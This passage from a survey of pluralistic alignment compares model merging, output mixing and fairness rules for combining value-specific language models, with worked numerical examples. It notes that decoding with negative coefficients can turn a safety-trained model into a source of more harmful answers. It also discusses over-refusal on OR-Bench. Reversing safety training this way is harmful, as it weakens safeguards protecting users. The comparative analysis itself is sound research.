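A better reply for groups is that the threshold can be adjusted. At a threshold of 0, a pair stays in the data if its gaps sum to more than 0. The pair with gaps of 1 and −0.5 would then stay in the first group's dataset. In the second group's dataset the other answer is the chosen one, so the gaps become −1 and 0.5, and the filter removes the pair. Each contested pair trains only the model of the group with more at stake, which is a reasonable way to settle many disputes. But this requires a fair comparison of how strongly the two groups feel. Reward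 models learn from choices, and the Pell Grant example showed that choices don't record strength of feeling. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that both groups' scores should be equally spread out.

Developers could also use VC-Soup only for the values the groups share and settle contested questions by another method. That would be a sensible division of labour, but merging would then no longer resolve the disagreement.

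### Keeping the deltas apart

If the contested examples stay in the training data, developers have to deal with the conflict in the weights. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MVA, an earlier method from the same research group that does this during training. MVA trains the value-specific models one after another and penalizes statistical dependence between each new delta and the earlier ones. The penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear dependence. A simpler penalty that only pushed the deltas towards right angles generally produced worse fronts.

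MVA also lets each merge coefficient take any value from 0 to 1, without requiring the coefficients to add up to one. Averaging shrinks the change to the weights. For example, two deltas of length 1 at right angles have an even average of length 0.71 and a sum of length 1.41. MVA uses validation data to find the combinations of coefficients on the Pareto front.

On Anthropic's dataset, a plain soup scored −0.140 for helpfulness and 0.098 for harmlessness. The independence penalty alone raised these scores to 1.560 and 0.519, the freer coefficients alone raised them to 0.663 and 0.331, and both together raised them to 1.660 and 0.606. The penalty evidently accounted for most of the improvement. However, it requires each new model to train against the deltas of the earlier ones, so organisations would have to share their deltas and agree on an order of training. The ingredients of a rewarded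 soup need no coordination beyond a common reference model.

The group's two methods rest on nearly opposite ideas of a good merge. MVA pushes the similarity between deltas towards zero, while VC-Soup's inventors attribute its success to the deltas becoming more similar. The two papers also define conflict with opposite signs. Both definitions use gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss for a given value. Xu and colleagues treat a large product of two values' gradients as strong interference in the 2025 paper, but treat a negative product as conflict in the 2026 paper. The later definition is easier to defend because a positive product ordinarily means that the same small change helps both values. If methods with opposite aims both improve on plain soups, the similarity of the deltas probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

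The plain soup's helpfulness score also changed between the two papers, from −0.140 in the 2025 experiment to 1.624 in the 2026 experiment, which is almost as high as the complete MVA method scored in 2025. Both experiments used Anthropic's dataset, LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA adapters of the same size and the same kind of reward models. Neither table gives the soup's coefficients, which are a likely cause of the difference. If the baseline can vary this much, a reader can't tell how much conflict a method has removed.

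*Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, also concerns deltas that are too similar, but its method, DisAlign, acts during the merge. Real data often reflects several values at once, so much of what models learn overlaps even when they are trained for different values. A developer who raises the coefficient for one value may then unintentionally change the others. DisAlign first extracts what the models share, a "consensus anchor" and a subspace around it. It then splits the remainder into separate components for each value, so a developer can adjust one with less effect on the rest.

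Suppose that two models have only two weights each, and that one delta is (0.5, 0.3) and the other is (0.5, −0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0.1), which leaves remainders of (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). A developer can now double the first remainder without doubling the change to the first weight, on which the models agree. Subtracting the average makes no difference to an ordinary soup, because its coefficients add up to one and so restore the whole average. Any advantage must come from scaling the shared and separate parts differently or from the way DisAlign divides up the remainders.

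Unlike VC-Soup, DisAlign keeps the disagreement and tries to give each value its own control. Its tests are also closer to values in the ordinary sense, because their three datasets are based on different value frameworks. In them, DisAlign separated values better and controlled them more accurately than existing methods. But giving each value its own control doesn't settle who should set it when one model has to serve everybody. If two groups want opposite settings of the same component, separating it from the others doesn't reconcile them.

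### Mixing data or merging with care

A simpler alternative is to pool well-chosen data and train one model. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of mixing data with twelve existing ways of merging models and a new one, aiming to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For the merges, they trained five models on different kinds of preference data, three for a single quality each and two for a pair of qualities each.

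Several of the merge rules work weight by weight. They delete the smallest changes in each delta, or random ones, and some then use a vote across the models to decide whether a weight should go up or down. Yang and colleagues point out that editing single weights can disrupt patterns that span whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. TSVM avoids this by breaking each layer's delta into ranked components, keeping the strongest, and making the components from different models as independent as possible before adding them. Yang and colleagues' method, RESM, builds on TSVM. It gives more influence to unusually large changes, on the theory that small ones are mostly noise, and varies the number of components from layer to layer.

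The table gives the average percentage gain over the original model on the three qualities.

| Method | Gain on Llama-3-8B (%) | Gain on Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Equal weight averaging | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

On both models, the two plain averages did worse than the best data mixture, while TSVM and RESM did better. This is the clearest support for the view that merging works once conflict is removed or repaired. The other merge rules call for more caution because their results varied a good deal between the two models. Conflict also matters when mixing data, since Hummer beat the other mixtures by using a measure of conflict between datasets.

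RESM's large average gain on Llama came mostly from harmlessness, which improved by 34.72%, compared with 8.79% for honesty and 1.41% for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues measured harmlessness with two benchmarks. On SALAD-Bench, which tests for unsafe answers, RESM's score fell slightly, from 91.16 to 89.92. On OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests that sound dangerous, it rose from 26.97 to 69.27. The merged model had mostly become less inclined to refuse, which is an improvement for users, but few people would call it harmlessness. One of the voting methods, DELLA-Ties, ranked above the best data mixture although it made the model 1.36% less helpful. On Mistral, where the original model already scored 74.68 on OR-Bench, RESM's lead over the best mixture shrank to less than two percentage points.

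### Repairing the model after the merge

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, deal with conflict before, during and after the merge. Their data rates every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, which are again qualities of answers. The method has four stages:

1. Routing assigns each preference pair to the value on which the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected answer's by the most. After balancing, every value has 5,457 pairs.
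2. Each value gets its own LoRA adapter, which trains with DPO on that value's pairs alone.
3. A new rule merges the adapters weight by weight.
4. The merged model trains further on the data for all four values.

The second stage gives extra weight to pairs on which one value stands out. A pair with a gap of 3 on helpfulness and no gap on the other three values counts four times as much as a pair with a gap of 3 on all four. VC-Soup's filter tends to remove such lopsided pairs. If the ratings for all four values were equally spread out, the first pair would have a consistency score of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.7 would remove it.

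The merge rule keeps the largest 20% of the changes in each delta and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the surviving changes to determine whether the weight should go up or down, and discards changes in the opposite direction. It then averages the remaining changes, counting a model's change up to twice as much if it fits the preferences for that model's value. Kim and Lee measure this fit by using 128 preference pairs per value to estimate which small changes to the original model would favour the chosen answers.

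Suppose the surviving changes to one weight are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. They add up to 0.5, so the weight goes up and the third change is dropped. If the first change fits its value's preferences and the second doesn't, the first counts twice, and the result is (2 × 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.33. An even average of all three changes would be 0.17. This is in effect a vote at every weight, in which models that made larger changes count for more. That may be harmless for four compatible qualities, but a group whose model was often outvoted could lose much of what its model had learned.

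Kim and Lee scored the models on five benchmarks. The table gives the overall average for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and three of the individual results. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges written answers, and IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions. The honesty test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the better of two given answers, without having it write anything.

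| Model | Average | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 41.18 | 29.80 | 39.74 | 49.18 |
| Uniform soup of the four adapters | 46.36 | 31.20 | 34.94 | 67.21 |
| MAPES merge, no further training | 35.70 | 0.30 | 19.96 | 52.46 |
| The same merge, further DPO only | 46.39 | 24.90 | 34.01 | 68.85 |
| Complete MAPES | 49.02 | 34.20 | 39.93 | 72.13 |

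Immediately after the merge, the model performed worse on average than Kim and Lee's starting model. Its scores collapsed on the two benchmarks that require writing, with an Arena-Hard win rate of almost zero. It still scored higher than the starting model on tests that only require comparing or choosing between given answers. The merge had preserved some of what the adapters had learned about good answers but had nearly destroyed the model's ability to write them.

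Measurements of KL divergence point the same way. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that two models give to the next token t. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. If P gives two tokens 90% and 10% while Q gives each of them 50%, the divergence is 0.37. Kim and Lee found that the merged model's divergence from all four value-specific models rose sharply right after the merge, so the merged model wasn't close to any of the models it was supposed to combine.

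The uniform soup of the same adapters scored 46.36 without further training, so the collapse is specific to this merge rule. Kim and Lee don't isolate the cause. It may be the damage to row and column patterns that Yang and colleagues describe, or it may be the size of the changes. If only one model's change to a weight survives the trimming, the rule adopts it in full, whereas a uniform soup of four models uses a quarter of it.

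Further training repaired the damage within a few hundred steps. It combined ordinary DPO with a penalty on the merged model's KL divergence from the four value-specific models' averaged predictions. The repair therefore combines outputs, as the rival approach does, but only during training. DPO alone accounted for 10.7 of the 13.3 points regained. The KL penalty added the other 2.6, mainly through better results on IFEval and Arena-Hard, which contributed about equally. It also raised the honesty score by 3.3 points, but that is a difference of only two questions on a 61-question test.

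After a full round of further DPO, the elaborate merge scored 46.39, about the same as the 46.36 of a plain average with no further training. Only the complete method pulled ahead, by 2.7 points on this model and by 1.7 to 4.2 points across the four models that Kim and Lee tested. But the plain average had used only three quarters as much training, and a fairer test would give it the same last stage. The nearest comparison is with task arithmetic, another merge rule, which adds scaled deltas. With the last stage, task arithmetic reached 46.36, and a version of the voting rule without the preference weighting reached 47.29. These results suggest that the merge rule does contribute something once further training has repaired the merged model.

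The repair removes some of the flexibility that made merging attractive. A rewarded soup lets a developer change the coefficients at any time, but the last stage of MAPES pools the data for all values and produces a single model. Users can still write target scores for the four values into the prompt, though Kim and Lee caution that this doesn't guarantee fine control. To change the balance in the weights, a developer would have to merge and train again.

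It is also uncertain how much conflict there was to resolve. Kim and Lee compared the directions in which each value's data would push the original model's weights. The average cosine between them was 0.51, and all six pairs of values had positive cosines. For 71% of the weights examined, at least one value's data pushed in the opposite direction from the others, but random directions would produce such disagreement for 87.5% of them. Kim and Lee accept that these figures don't show that improving one value must harm another. Some small change to the model improves all four values at once, and further training can find it. There may be no such change for two groups that want opposite answers to the same question.

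## The case for combining outputs and leaving the models separate

Filtering the data, separating the deltas and retraining after the merge all aim to produce a single set of weights. A third group of researchers would keep the value-specific models separate and combine their next-token predictions whenever a user asks something, an approach called output mixing. It has a theoretical advantage over merging because the mathematics of fine-tuning defines what a compromise between several models should look like, and output mixing can target that compromise directly.

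### What a principled compromise would be

The derivation starts from the formula behind DPO. When developers train a model on reward r_i with the usual KL penalty, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z_i(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that developers instead train one model on the weighted sum of all the rewards, with coefficients λ_i that add up to one. By the same formula, the ideal policy is proportional to

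$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big)$$

The first equation implies that exp(r_i/β) equals Z_i π_i/π_ref. Put this into the second expression and the reference model cancels, because the coefficients add up to one. The Z_i terms don't depend on the answer, so they disappear in the rescaling. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\lambda_i}$$

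The best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is therefore the normalized product of the separate policies, each raised to the power of its coefficient. The rewards no longer appear in the formula, so a developer who has the value-specific models needs no reward model and no further training. The general name for such a combination is a product of experts, the term used in *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026).

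In this invented example, two groups disagree about a question with three possible answers. Group 1 favours A, group 2 favours C, and B lies between them.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's model | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Group 2's model | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Equal-weight product | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Plain average of probabilities | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |

For the product, A and C each start with √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089, and B starts with √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19. Dividing each by their total of 0.369 gives the third row. An answer needs some support from both models to do well in the product, while strong support from one is enough in the plain average. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which model answers, so about four users in five would get one group's favourite.

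The product is the right target only for the standard KL penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the best policy for a family of penalties. If developers had trained the two models with the distributions in the KL formula swapped, starting from a reference model that gave each answer a probability of one third, the best policy for the equally weighted rewards would give B about 96%. Engineers usually choose the penalty to keep training stable, but it also determines how much the compromise favours the middle.

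Equal coefficients don't guarantee equal influence either, so the fairness of the target also depends on the reward scores behind it. Halving β for one group's model doubles the weight of that group's reward in the product. Agreement within a group has a similar effect, since consistent choices produce a model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers. If group 2's members were more divided and their model gave the answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the equal-weight product would be 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, and group 1's favourite would be the most likely answer.

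*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how much risk a model should accept, raises another objection. Its Proposition 5 concerns a balanced answer that neither of the original models is likely to give. If one model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other assigns them in reverse order, the product gives the middle answer a probability of only about 5%. That is correct by the models' own scores, because each rates the middle answer as low as the other model's top answer. The objection matters when those scores are a poor guide to what people would accept, for example because few raters saw a balanced answer. The paper's method trains one model with the desired level of risk as an input, so that it can learn intermediate behaviour.

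### One token at a time

Shi and colleagues call their algorithm multi-objective decoding. At each step, every value-specific model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. For each token, the algorithm raises each model's probability to the power λ_i, that model's coefficient, and multiplies the results. It then adds the token with the highest product to the answer. In practice, the algorithm adds up the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, after multiplying each by its model's coefficient.

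Combining outputs requires only that the models share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, while a soup also requires the same architecture and starting weights. Shi and colleagues could therefore combine a coding model with 7 billion weights and two chat models with 13 billion. With a coefficient of 0.75 for the coding model, the combination scored 45.12 on a coding test, compared with 41.68 for the coding model alone. Its score on school mathematics rose from 33 to 44, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. These tests measure skills and qualities of answers rather than groups' values, but the flexibility would also suit groups that trained their models separately and at different sizes.

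The coefficients can be negative, which reverses a preference. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for safer answers a coefficient of −1 and one trained for better answers a coefficient of 2. The harmlessness score dropped from −8.26 for the second model alone to −11.96. With coefficients of −2 and 3, the score fell further, while a soup with the same coefficients only repeated a single word. This demonstrates control, but it also means anyone who has a safety-trained model can use it to produce dangerous answers.

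The algorithm only approximates the target, because the target is a product over whole answers and the algorithm works token by token. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, as *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) sets out, so changing those probabilities changes the policy over answers. But rescaling at every token gives a different policy from rescaling once over complete answers.

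Suppose that both groups' models begin an answer with "The right view is" 60% of the time and with "People disagree" 40% of the time. After the first opening, each model continues with its own group's view 99% of the time and with the other group's view 1% of the time. After the second, the two models continue identically. The token-by-token product for the opening stays at 60 to 40, so the algorithm picks "The right view is" and then has to choose between two partisan endings with equal products. If the product is instead taken over whole answers, each partisan answer gets 0.6 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06, while the "People disagree" answer gets 0.4. After rescaling, the "People disagree" answer has 77% of the probability.

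A rule applied only to the next token can't account for a conflict that comes later in the sentence. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) measured this problem in a different setting, where text had to satisfy constraints on form and meaning. In every domain, uncorrected sampling from the token-level product approximated the whole-answer product significantly less well than methods designed to approximate it. The usual correction is to draw drafts from an easier distribution, then reject or reweight them according to their probability under the target, but each draft requires more computation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

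### The argument against averaging weights

Rame and colleagues' case for merging requires that, for every weighting of the rewards, some soup does as well as the best policy. Shi and colleagues prove that this condition can fail even when every model in the soup is perfectly trained. Their counterexample is a tiny network with two layers of weights and three possible answers. Each of three rewards gives one point to a different answer and none to the others. The reference model gives all three answers the same probability, and β is 1.

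The ideal model for reward i has a logit of 1 for answer i and 0 for the rest. One weight in each of its two layers is 1, and every other weight is 0. Merging multiplies each of those two weights by the coefficient λ_i, and the network multiplies the results together, so the merged logit for answer i is λ_i². For a user who weights the rewards 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the target logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the best policy gives the three answers with probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%. A merged model with the same numbers as coefficients has logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9, and its probabilities are 27%, 30% and 42%.

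No coefficients that add up to one can hit the target. They would have to be the square roots 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged but make the sum of the coefficients larger.

The proof shows that soups are not always optimal, but the soup in the example misses the target by only a few percentage points. The failure also depends on the rule that coefficients add up to one. The example's equal probabilities arise if the reference model's weights are all zero. In that case, a developer who drops that rule can use the three square roots as coefficients and reach the target exactly. MVA, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, already drops the rule. Shi and colleagues' theorem proves that soups fall short for some networks, but it doesn't show how closely large language models resemble those networks.

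Two models can behave identically and still have very different weights. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, multiplies one set of numbers (queries) by another (keys). Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the altered model's weights with those of an unaltered one cancels much of what the two have in common. Shi and colleagues tested this on two models they had trained for relevance and factual accuracy. Merging the models and mixing their outputs worked about equally well until the researchers reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model. Merging then performed clearly worse than mixing.

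Fine-tuning from a shared reference model is unlikely to reverse signs in this way because it changes the weights only a little. The test is therefore a weak argument against ordinary soups, but it matters for groups that want to merge models with different origins. Output mixing would still work for those models.

### How much better the answers were

In the main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained one LLaMA-2-7B model each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then tested ten mixtures on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the average reward for six of these mixtures, weighted by the coefficients.

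| Coefficients (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Output mixing | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Output mixing won seven of the ten comparisons. The soup won the other three, all with a coefficient of at least 0.4 for helpfulness. In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% improvement, from 0.39 to 0.44. The percentage is hard to interpret because these reward scores have no natural zero. The scores of the three original models ranged from −0.83 to 1.91 on helpfulness alone, so a difference of 0.05 is small.

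A better baseline for the equal mixture is choosing one of the three models at random for each prompt. This comparison is the test of linear mode connectivity.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Output mixing | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Output mixing did slightly better than random choice overall and the soup slightly worse, but neither matched random choice on every quality. With the same coefficients, the soup leaned towards helpfulness and output mixing towards the other two qualities, so some of the difference in the average may come from the choice of coefficients.

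Another experiment gives output mixing clearer support. Shi and colleagues used DPO to train three Mistral-7B models for helpfulness, complexity and length, and stopped the training early. On 200 prompts, mixing the models' outputs equally averaged 59.52 over five measures of quality, above all three original models, which scored 58.95, 58.47 and 57.02. The soup scored 57.78, below two of the original models. In Kong and colleagues' test of helpfulness and safety, however, plain soups ranked above a method that mixes outputs. The advantage of output mixing seems to depend on the task and the training.

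### Separate models for separate communities

None of these tests involves groups of people. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) does, using a looser form of combination in which a large base model exchanges text with several small community models. Feng and colleagues made six of the community models by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts, without using preference judgments. The base model can be a commercial system whose weights are private, so outsiders couldn't merge it with the community models.

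The system has three modes, one for each kind of pluralism:

1. In the Overton mode, every community model comments on the user's question, and the base model summarises the comments in one answer.
2. In the steerable mode, the base model picks the comment that best reflects a requested value or group and bases its answer on that comment.
3. In the distributional mode, the base model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability to each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

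The last mode uses the plain average from the earlier table. For two equal groups, it would give B only 19%. That is right for reproducing the population's opinions, but finding an answer both groups can accept requires a different formula.

Feng and colleagues tested the Overton mode on 3,132 situations from a dataset that lists the values at stake in each. They used another language model to check which values an answer reflected. With the chat-trained version of Llama-2-70B, coverage rose from 19% to 36%. With Llama-2-7B it fell from 17% to 15%, probably because a small base model is poor at summarising six comments. The figures also depend on the checking model. ChatGPT's coverage with the community models was 29% under one checker and 55% under another, although it improved under both.

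The steerable mode's most direct test of group opinions was OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions. The system had to name the most common answer among people of a given party, religion, race or other category. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 44.8% to 50.8%. For groups defined by political party, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 54.0%, which is consistent with the community models having been trained on political material.

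Feng and colleagues tested the distributional mode on survey answers from many countries. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the system's probabilities and the survey results, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding the community models reduced ChatGPT's distance from 0.435 to 0.316. A version that they treated as ChatGPT before alignment training scored 0.360 on its own, so the community models more than offset the loss of accuracy that such training seems to cause. Combining that version with the community models gave the lowest distance, 0.274.

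Adding a community is easy because the existing models don't need retraining. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on Asian or African cultural material, the average distance fell by another 5.2% for Asian countries or 6.7% for African ones, and results elsewhere held steady. A new model can also be added to a soup, but each addition changes the merged weights and hence the answers to every question.

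Keeping the community models separate doesn't give the communities control over the final answer. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments appeared in it in any form (57.7% for the social media models and 44.7% for the news models). About a third of the answer's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The base model edits the comments into an answer, and its own training influences what it leaves out.

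*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes the method for assuming that each community model represents its population well, calling this "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". The objection applies equally to merging, since a merged model made from a poor model of a group represents that group no better than the poor model does. With separate models, members of a group can at least inspect and challenge the comments made on their behalf.

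Other researchers have built on the design. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) defends systems of cooperating models in general as a flexible way to address problems of fairness and pluralism. *VITAL* (2025) reuses the community models in a benchmark for pluralism in healthcare, and *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses Modular Pluralism as a baseline for its own framework. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the complexity and delay of running several models, and instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

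### The price of running every model

A model soup takes no more compute or memory to run than one of the models averaged into it, whereas multi-objective decoding runs every value-specific model for every token. LoRA adapters save memory because the models can share one copy of the frozen weights, but each model still has to compute its own prediction.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares how many models different methods run. An earlier method, GenARM, freezes one large model and guides it with a small reward model for each preference, trained to score one token at a time. It multiplies the large model's probabilities by powers of the small models' probabilities, so it too uses a weighted product. PARM replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the coefficients as an input. Lin and colleagues showed that a reward model with 7 billion weights could guide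 a model with 65 billion. The table applies the paper's model counts to six groups, with models of those sizes.

| Method | Large models run per token | Small models run per token | Total weights used (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| PARM | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| GenARM | 1 | 6 | 107 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 6 | 0 | 390 |

The amount of computation output mixing needs depends heavily on whether the separate models have to be large. Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models of 7 billion weights each add 10.4% to the computation of a base model with 405 billion, their stand-in for GPT-4, whose size is unknown. For the steerable mode they estimate only 1.7%, assuming the system calls one community model. But in the method they describe, the base model chooses among the comments of all six, so all six must run. In the distributional mode, the base model has to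 process the question six times, once with each comment, which adds far more computation than the community models do.

Defenders of merging can reply that a modest improvement in reward doesn't justify six times the computation for every answer. A developer could also do the extra computation only once, by training a single model to imitate the mixture. The last stage of Kim and Lee's method does something similar with averaged predictions, though the resulting model has a fixed balance between values.

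They can also argue that the poor results come from training the models separately rather than from averaging their weights. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) presents LambdaMix, which still gives each objective its own LoRA adapter but trains all the adapters together. During training, the same list of coefficients determines both how the adapters mix to produce an answer and how much each reward counts in the update. The adapters therefore learn to work as a mixture, and a user can change the coefficients later without retraining. In tests with four models, LambdaMix achieved a higher hypervolume (higher is better) than all the merged and preference-conditioned baselines on the paper's first two tasks. The experiments covered helpfulness, harmlessness, mathematics and instruction-following,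 so they again concern qualities and skills.

Beating other merged models doesn't show that joint training matches output mixing. Joint training also prevents the models from being trained independently, which both output mixing and the original soups allow.

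## The case for fairness rules: protecting the worst-off group or bargaining

The product formula behind output mixing and Rame and colleagues' guarantee for soups both rely on a weighted sum of rewards. Adding rewards is natural when one person wants several things, but adding them across groups is a moral position, because a large gain for one group can outweigh a loss for another that gets nothing in return. A fourth set of researchers treats the sum as one rule among several and wants developers to justify choosing it over rules that protect the worst-off group or imitate a fair bargain.

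A fairness rule can be used with merging because it selects one option from a set, and that set can be all the merges of two value-specific models.

### From sums to bargains

Let V_m be the average score that a model gets from group m. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, cover three rules with one formula for M groups with positive scores:

$$W_\alpha(V) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

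The number α controls how much extra weight low scores get. At α = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which the utilitarian rule maximizes. As α approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean (the M-th root of the scores' product), which economists call Nash welfare. As α falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest score, and maximizing that score is the egalitarian rule, also known as max-min.

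Suppose one model scores 0.9 with group 1 and 0.1 with group 2, while a second scores 0.4 with both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the utilitarian rule selects the first model. The geometric means are 0.3 and 0.4, and the minimums are 0.1 and 0.4, so the bargaining rule and the worst-off rule both select the second.

*MaxMin-RLHF* takes the egalitarian rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The rule depends only on the worst-off group's score, so with three groups it can't distinguish a merge that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 from one that scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third, and so on. In this example it picks the second merge. Leximin also guarantees a choice on the Pareto front, which the plain egalitarian rule does not.

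Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, adds a disagreement point: the score d_m that each group would have if the groups failed to agree. Among the options that leave no group below its disagreement score, the rule picks the one that maximizes the product of the gains:

$$\max \prod_{m=1}^{M} (V_m - d_m)$$

The argument for the product is that it follows from a few conditions on a fair agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies the rule to a different bargaining problem, lists three of them:

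- Pareto optimality: the chosen option is on the Pareto front.
- Anonymity: swapping the groups' names makes no difference to the outcome.
- Invariance to affine transformations: multiplying one group's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choice.

The best-known option for the fourth condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the outcome stay the same if developers remove options that the rule would not have selected. Only maximizing the product of gains meets all four conditions. Economists have also derived this solution from models in which impatient negotiators take turns making offers.

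### One family of merges, several answers

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be. Two groups each have a value-specific model, and a merge gives coefficient λ to group 1's model and 1 − λ to group 2's. The groups score the merge as follows:

$$R_1 = 1 - (1-\lambda)^2, \qquad R_2 = 1 - \lambda^2$$

Each group gives its own model a score of 1 and the other group's model a score of 0. Both groups score an even merge at 0.75, well above the 0.5 that linear mode connectivity requires, so merging works well in this example and the only difficulty is choosing the merging weight λ.

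Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of the population. A utilitarian who counts people equally maximizes 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂. The slope of that sum is 1.6(1 − λ) − 0.4λ, which is zero at λ = 0.8, so the best coefficient equals group 1's share of the population. The egalitarian rule gives λ = 0.5, because R₁ rises with λ while R₂ falls, and the lower of the two is highest where they are equal.

Nash bargaining requires a disagreement score for each group, which is how the group scores the outcome if there is no agreement. If everyone would then keep the reference model, which group 1 scores at 0.5 and group 2 at 0, the rule maximizes (R₁ − 0.5) × R₂, and the best coefficient is about 0.63.

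| Rule | λ | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, counting people equally | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Utilitarian, counting groups equally | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Egalitarian or leximin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Nash bargaining, weighted by population | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

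Compared with the population-weighted sum, the egalitarian rule lowers the average by 0.09 and more than doubles group 2's score. But a utilitarian who counts groups equally also ends up at 0.5, so in this example the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 comes entirely from whether we count people or groups. Zhong and colleagues weight every group equally and acknowledge that this is "a modeling and normative choice".

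Bargaining can also account for population shares by raising each party's gain to a power, a generalisation from 1977 that *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses. With powers of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficient rises to 0.78, close to the utilitarian answer.

The disagreement point also has a large effect. Group 1 does better than group 2 in the unweighted bargain only because the reference model already suits it. If both disagreement scores were 0, the coefficient would be 0.5. A reference model may suit group 1 because group 1 wrote most of the training text, and bargaining would then preserve that advantage. If each group could fall back on its own model instead, both disagreement scores would be 1 and no merge could improve on them.

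Every coefficient in the table is also the best choice for some weighted sum. For example, a utilitarian who weighted the groups 63% and 37% would pick the same merge as the bargainers. A fairness rule here amounts to a reason for choosing particular weights, and it is easy to use in the selection phase of a rewarded soup.

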